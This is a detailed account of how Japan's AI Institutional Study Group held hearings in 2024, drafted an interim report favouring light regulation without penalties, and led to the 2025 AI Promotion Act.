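The discussions raised practical doubts about several of the usual tools. AI changes so quickly that a safety certificate might be valid for only a short time. Setting a threshold in computing operations would require defining the technology carefully. Developers cannot always explain a model's output, however strictly the law requires it. One member noted that the briefing papers covered mainly Europe and the United States, and asked what China and Russia were doing.

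### The hearings, 23 August to 12 September

The witnesses on 23 August included Kentaro Torisawa of NICT, Makoto Taiji of RIKEN and Junichi Tsujii of AIST, all researchers at public institutes. Torisawa reported NICT's estimate that about a tenth of the rescue requests on X after the Noto Peninsula earthquake were fake. He expected AI to produce more false information than people could handle, so Japan would need other AI to counter it. He argued that strict rules might weaken these defences while attackers ignored the law. For example, a model trained without any harmful material would be unable to recognise or rebut it. He therefore wanted safety requirements to depend on the user and the purpose.

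Taiji asked the group to consider AI for scientific research separately. Its dangers include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Taiji thought these dangers called for uniform international rules, whereas rules for everyday AI could vary with national law and custom. Tsujii was concerned about products that combine AI from several suppliers, and wanted the law to make clear who was responsible for them.

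The education company Benesse spoke as a user of AI. Its slides describe giving 15,000 employees a chatbot in April 2023 and launching an AI helper for children's summer research projects that July. The interim report later cited Benesse as an example of a company building services on other companies' AI. The report also mentions interviews with local governments. No local government appeared in September, so at least one probably spoke on 23 August.

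On 10 September two Japanese AI companies opposed new regulation. ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, argued that nobody can judge an AI system's risk without knowing its use, so existing laws for each field, together with soft law, were the best approach. Furukawa said many people thought Japan had no law on AI only because the authorities had not explained how existing laws applied to it. Furukawa also doubted the value of many disclosure duties. For example, companies use different methods for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), so people could not compare the published results.

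Preferred Networks, which develops AI models, questioned whether any evidence in Japan justified a law. Its representative, Shuhei Fujimura, expected the market to weed out unethical AI, since companies care about their reputations, and wanted legislation only where that failed. He also opposed rules based on a model's size, because data quality was becoming more important, and thought it unrealistic to expect foreign companies to give Japan information about security. When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, Fujimura could think of nothing in particular.

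However, the Cabinet Office's minutes show that another witness, the delivery company Yamato Transport, said existing transport rules stopped it from using AI freely and that its field needed revised law. The remaining witness, Hiroki Takamura, who works on international AI standards, explained that the EU asks its standards bodies to write technical standards to go with its laws. Japan led nearly 30% of the 67 projects in the main international committee on AI standards, but had no comparable link between standards and legislation at home.

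Members partly accepted the companies' case. One found the combination of existing laws and soft law convincing. Another replied that the group still had to decide whether existing laws were sufficient, and someone cited driverless vehicles as a case those laws had not foreseen. Someone also suggested that regulation could protect companies as well as restrict them, since clear standards make it easier to do business with confidence.

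The American companies disagreed with each other on 12 September, and Microsoft made the most demanding proposal. It wanted existing law to cover applications, but it also wanted developers to notify the government about very capable models, and the operators of the computing infrastructure used to train them to be licensed. These operators can see when a customer's training passes a computing threshold, so the government could check whether the developer had given notice. Microsoft accepted that computing power might become a poorer measure of capability as small models improved, but preferred it for now because the United States and Europe used it.

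Google wanted regulation at the point of use, with each ministry applying existing law in its own field and a central body collecting their knowledge. It accepted that developers should publish information about known risks, within limits set by privacy and intellectual property. But it thought the companies that put AI into products should handle incident reports, since developers have no direct contact with users.

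Meta, represented by Facebook Japan, defended its policy of letting outsiders download and modify its Llama models. It argued that many independent experts could find and fix faults, and that a developer should not be liable if someone downstream misused a model. One member agreed that open models helped more people use AI, but worried that an exemption for them would create a loophole and be unfair to other developers.

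NTT preferred starting with guidelines, collecting cases of harm and then legislating where the cases justified it. It wanted the law to prohibit specific harmful practices, because it considered a list of approved ones excessive regulation. The banking group SMFG also favoured laws based on actual misuse, and asked that any Japanese statute match those of other countries. Osamu Sudo, the academic witness that day, put more emphasis on liability and wanted clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

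These were mostly companies describing rules they would accept, which often suited their businesses. Google and Meta put much of the responsibility on the companies using their models. Microsoft was willing to accept duties on models and infrastructure, though a large company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer. According to the study group's minutes, several members concluded they needed more examples of harm. One also said soft law alone was too weak, and that ministries should monitor companies and change guidelines, regulations or statutes as necessary.

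### Fifteen weeks without a meeting

The group did not meet again until 26 December. On 30 September, Fujii and Tsunoda (2024), two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, still expected the interim report that autumn. They wrote this in *NIALSにおける「AIラウンドテーブル」の概要報告*, a summary of a round table on AI. Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as prime minister at the start of October, and the deadline passed. The December minutes record no reason for the delay.

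Officials continued to work on the bill. Their November paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau already had the later Act's title and its layout of four chapters and 28 articles. None of the chapters dealt with penalties. The officials modeled the bill on a 2014 act on health and medical strategy and set its articles beside their own.

By the December version, officials had provisionally named the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister would lead. They hoped for cabinet approval in late February 2025. They argued that Japan's basic laws on science and on digital society covered neither national security nor the whole path from research to use. To justify the headquarters, they also cited Ishiba's speech of 4 October, in which he had promised stronger central direction of AI policy.

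The December version also provided for national guidelines and for investigating cases in which AI harmed people's rights. Officials said companies' duties were to use AI to make their work more efficient and to create new industries. They did not mention the duty to cooperate with the government that later appeared in the Act.

### The draft report, 26 December

The members discussed the draft for an hour before the ministers' session. In August they had been most divided over how far to compel companies, but in most of the recorded comments they now accepted a light law. One member opposed penalties as a first step, because everybody would then argue over the exact wording of each duty, and thought the government could consider the next stage once the law was working. Another wanted any duties to be clear and limited to what was necessary. According to one comment, industry was watching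 incident reporting most closely. According to another, there would be many questions about how much information companies would have to provide.

According to the minutes of the early session, some members still saw gaps. One said that certain open models could produce images of well-known characters, causing very large losses to Japanese rights holders. Another mentioned foreign court cases over whether chatbots had led people to suicide or violence. The minutes also record concern that individual ministries might act too slowly if the central body did not push them.

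The draft recommended legislation to strengthen central direction of AI policy and provide for a national strategy. The government would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and encourage companies to follow them. It would also survey how companies developed and used AI, investigate serious incidents, advise those involved and inform the public. Because this work would require information, the draft said the law should allow the government to ask Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate. Medical devices, self-driving cars and infrastructure would remain under existing laws, and ministries would set an example by buying and using AI properly.

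The AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's draft *Interim Report*, in its official English translation, supports legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts are unlikely to work. It says Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules might make them hold back unnecessarily from research or new services. Penalties make a law easier to enforce, but they take time to define and make the law less flexible. A law without them could still influence companies by stating their responsibilities clearly. This argument is plausible for companies that already care about compliance, but it is a weaker answer to the member who had seen foreign companies lose interest when they heard there was no penalty.

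Five members spoke at the joint session that followed. One, speaking for consumers, wanted strict legal controls on fraud. Another praised the draft for taking business activity into account, and a third thought it offered the world a Japanese model distinct from the EU's comprehensive regulation. Matsuo then asked the members to approve the draft, and nobody objected.

Ishiba then told Kiuchi and other ministers to prepare a bill in line with the draft for early submission to parliament. According to the minutes, he also announced an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. The Japan Times reported that day that full-scale legislative work would now begin on the basis of the report, although officials had already drafted much of the structure.

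### The public consultation and adoption

The public could comment on the draft from 27 December to 23 January. The Cabinet Office received 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and 38 companies and other organisations sent 340. Around three quarters of the individuals' comments were about matters such as false information and regulation. The organisations mostly worried that government surveys and certification might become excessive, or that Japan's rules would differ from other countries'.

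The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group led by Hiroshi Mikitani, opposed penalties and warned against a certification scheme unique to Japan. It supported inquiries into malicious companies, provided the government set clear limits on whom it would investigate. It also questioned whether it was fair that a general chatbot may recommend a particular insurance product while a company offering a dedicated financial advice service has to be careful about existing regulations. The association wanted an early decision on whether general chatbots should follow the same rules as people.

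Meanwhile, officials were settling the wording of the bill. On 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, the Cabinet Office answered the Legislation Bureau's comments on individual articles. One question was whether the public should take an interest in AI itself or, as the draft implied, in the promotion of AI research.

The study group and the Council held their last joint meeting on 4 February. The secretariat had updated the report to reflect a new American executive order and had added labour law and the suicide prevention act to its list of relevant laws. The revised text also gave examples of what the Hiroshima principles require, and stressed retraining and public understanding of AI. The secretariat expanded the passage on false information, which concerned many individuals, to add that some rules require companies to tell users when a service uses AI, or to label AI-generated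 content. It told members that the substance of the report was unchanged.

Members generally welcomed the result, but one said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another wanted the new central body to have expert staff, a sufficient budget and the power to gather information quickly. The same member said it should publish its reasoning as far as possible, with independent audits where secrecy was necessary. Matsuo asked for approval, again nobody objected, and the draft became the final interim report. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Kiuchi closed the meeting by promising to aim for a bill in the current session of parliament.

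### The AI Promotion Act and after

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and submitted it to parliament, according to a newsletter by Fukuoka, one of the study group's lawyers. Parliament passed it on 28 May, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The Act provides for national guidelines, research into cases where AI infringes people's rights, and advice to businesses. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalties, as the group had preferred. The official summary also mentions a review clause, an idea a member had raised at the first meeting.

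The study group's seventh meeting was its last. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which was at work by September 2025, has the statutory basis that the study group and the Council lacked. It prepares the AI Basic Plan and can ask government bodies for cooperation. The Act put ministers at the centre of AI policy, and none of its four chapters is devoted to an expert council.
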